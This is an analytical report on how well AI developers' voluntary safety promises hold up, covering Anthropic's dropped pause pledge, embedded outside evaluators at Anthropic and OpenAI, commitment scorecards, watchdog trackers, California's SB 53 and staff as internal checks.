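Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would need. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. For the most part, Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached the next level.

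On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to slow down even if other developers did not. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, this could lead to "a world that is less safe" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost). The promise was always going to be hard to keep once rivals were close.

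Many people who follow AI safety thought Anthropic had broken its word by making the change, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitment was worth anything, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Investors were less troubled. Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

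On 30 November, Anthropic said it had nonetheless postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. So a company may pause without having pledged to, but Anthropic chose the length of this delay, and nobody could have held it to a longer one.

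### Outside evaluators

Anthropic was the first to act on the September pledges. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, announced that the company had started giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, and METR can dispute a redaction in public. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

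Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's assessment began before the September pledge and is separate from it, so later reports may reveal more.

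OpenAI's version arrived on 16 November and is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months. Transluce gets six weeks from early December. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which the agreement with the attorneys general protects.

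Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

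OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several developers signed with President Trump in late September. It did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads this as a retreat, though he thinks the assessors are good choices and hopes the pilot will lead to more. By early December, Anthropic had kept most of its pledge with one evaluator, and OpenAI had kept part of its own.

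| Promise | Where it came from | How long it lasted | Who could check | Cost of breaking or weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons | Staff protest | Over six and a half years | Anyone could read it; only insiders saw the contracts | Bad press, a union drive |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power | The company | Team disbanded after ten months | OpenAI and the team | Resignations |
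| Anthropic: pause without safeguards | The company | Two years and five months | Mostly Anthropic | Lost trust |
| Anthropic: outside evaluators | Executives, with staff pressure | Still in force | METR, within limits | Not tested |
| OpenAI: outside evaluators | Executives, with staff pressure | Narrower terms after nine weeks | The assessors, within limits | Criticism from former staff |

The promise that Google's staff forced it to make lasted longest, but this is weak evidence that pressure makes promises last. Google may have kept its promise only while it had little to lose by refusing military work.

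### What makes a promise hard to drop?

A promise with a date and a measurable result leaves less room for argument about whether it was kept. OpenAI's 20% promise had no agreed way to measure it. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that could match everything the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme could find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic chose a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and it assessed the result itself. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

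Outside evaluators need access early enough to find a problem. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Evaluators also need the right to report what a company refused to show them. Transluce has this right at OpenAI and will publish which of its requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

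None of these promises carried a fixed penalty. A union can take a broken AI clause to arbitration, but nobody could do the same for OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team. Commitments also need someone who can keep complaining when they are broken. The Superalignment team knew it was not getting the computing power it was owed, but OpenAI could disband it. DeepMind's organisers, by contrast, have kept asking for the weapons pledge to be restored since Google dropped it. They have not succeeded, but the subject is still on the company's agenda.

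Of these features, a penalty for breaking the commitment and a group that outlasts the campaign probably matter most, because a company that can rewrite its own policy can remove a date or a measurement along with the promise. Revisions can be routine, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

### Scores and outside trackers

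Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies had made to the Biden administration. They split each promise into specific actions and looked for public evidence that the company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Their average on that promise was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

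A zero in this study may mean that a company did nothing or that it kept its security measures secret. The method therefore rewards disclosure, which is useful but different from safety. It also covers only eight promises. OpenAI's 20% pledge was not among them, so the company could come first a year after disbanding Superalignment.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a slowdown in AI development, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts reviews public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people. The index measures the quality of a company's practices more than whether it has kept its word, so a company that promises little and keeps its promises could still get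 a bad grade.

Several groups track developers' promises. METR publishes a comparison of developers' safety policies, last updated in December 2025. The site ConductAtlas annotates company documents and notes that OpenAI's 20% promise did not define how to measure computing power or verify the share. The Midas Project, a small American watchdog group, records changes to developers' policies and has graded companies on the promises they made in Seoul in 2024. Such groups can catch a quiet deletion like Google's within hours, but they cannot see when a company rejects a request for chips.

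Outside groups can hold developers to their promises more effectively when the law requires developers to keep them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this rule by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Vague wording in a framework can therefore weaken the legal duty to follow it.

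### Can staff be the internal check?

The Superalignment case gives some support to the idea from Astral Codex Ten that organised staff could make a company's promises credible. Staff knew that OpenAI had refused the team's requests for chips, but the public learned this from anonymous sources after the team was gone. An organised group might have objected while OpenAI could still supply the computing power. Staff can also see things that visiting evaluators miss, such as colleagues' Slack messages.

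One objection is that confidentiality prevents staff from telling outsiders what they know. The October dismissals at OpenAI have made this a serious worry. Many employees also know too little. A former OpenAI employee has said that information about safety procedures was so divided up that it was hard to tell what promises the company had made or whether it had kept them.

Evaluators could help with both problems, since they have permission to publish and can ask questions across teams. But under OpenAI's rules, if an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Few people will report a broken promise under those terms. An organised staff group could start by demanding that any employee be free to talk to the evaluators privately, which METR has also proposed.

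Employees who own shares might also keep quiet about a broken promise if exposing it would reduce their savings. Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, which would rule these employees out. Anthropic's shares rose after the November delay, which suggests that safety and the share price do not always conflict, but that was one announcement, and investors can accept a six-week delay much more easily than a cancelled model. Staff are therefore better suited to raising an alarm, and somebody without shares should make the final decision on whether a promise was broken.

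### Do voluntary promises delay laws?

In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices American business practices, asked Congress for an online privacy law. Online advertising networks adopted a voluntary code that summer. The next year a new FTC chairman dropped the request, and the code's membership later fell to a handful of companies. The change of administration may have ended the push for a law regardless of the code, but most companies lost interest in regulating themselves once the threat had passed.

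The White House Accord might have a similar effect. An administration that opposes regulation can cite it in support of that position, and according to NDTV, AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing down. But Trump had rejected new rules before anyone signed the Accord, so it cannot be the reason he opposes them.

Anthropic's scaling policy is the best example of a commitment with a lasting effect. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, says that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators could require what developers already did, which made it harder for companies to call the rules impossible. Embedded evaluators may also go from a voluntary commitment to a legal requirement, because Amodei now wants Congress to make them compulsory.

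Laws built this way can have the same weakness as the promises. SB 53 lets a developer loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect. Companies also tend to do less voluntarily than they would accept by law. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on its successors, while Amodei is asking Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Competition explains much of the difference, since a law would make rivals wait too.

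Voluntary promises seem to lay the groundwork for legislation when lawmakers are already drafting it, as in California, and to replace it when officials would rather not act. Campaigners who win a promise therefore have good reason to ask for a law requiring the same thing while the company is still keeping its promise.
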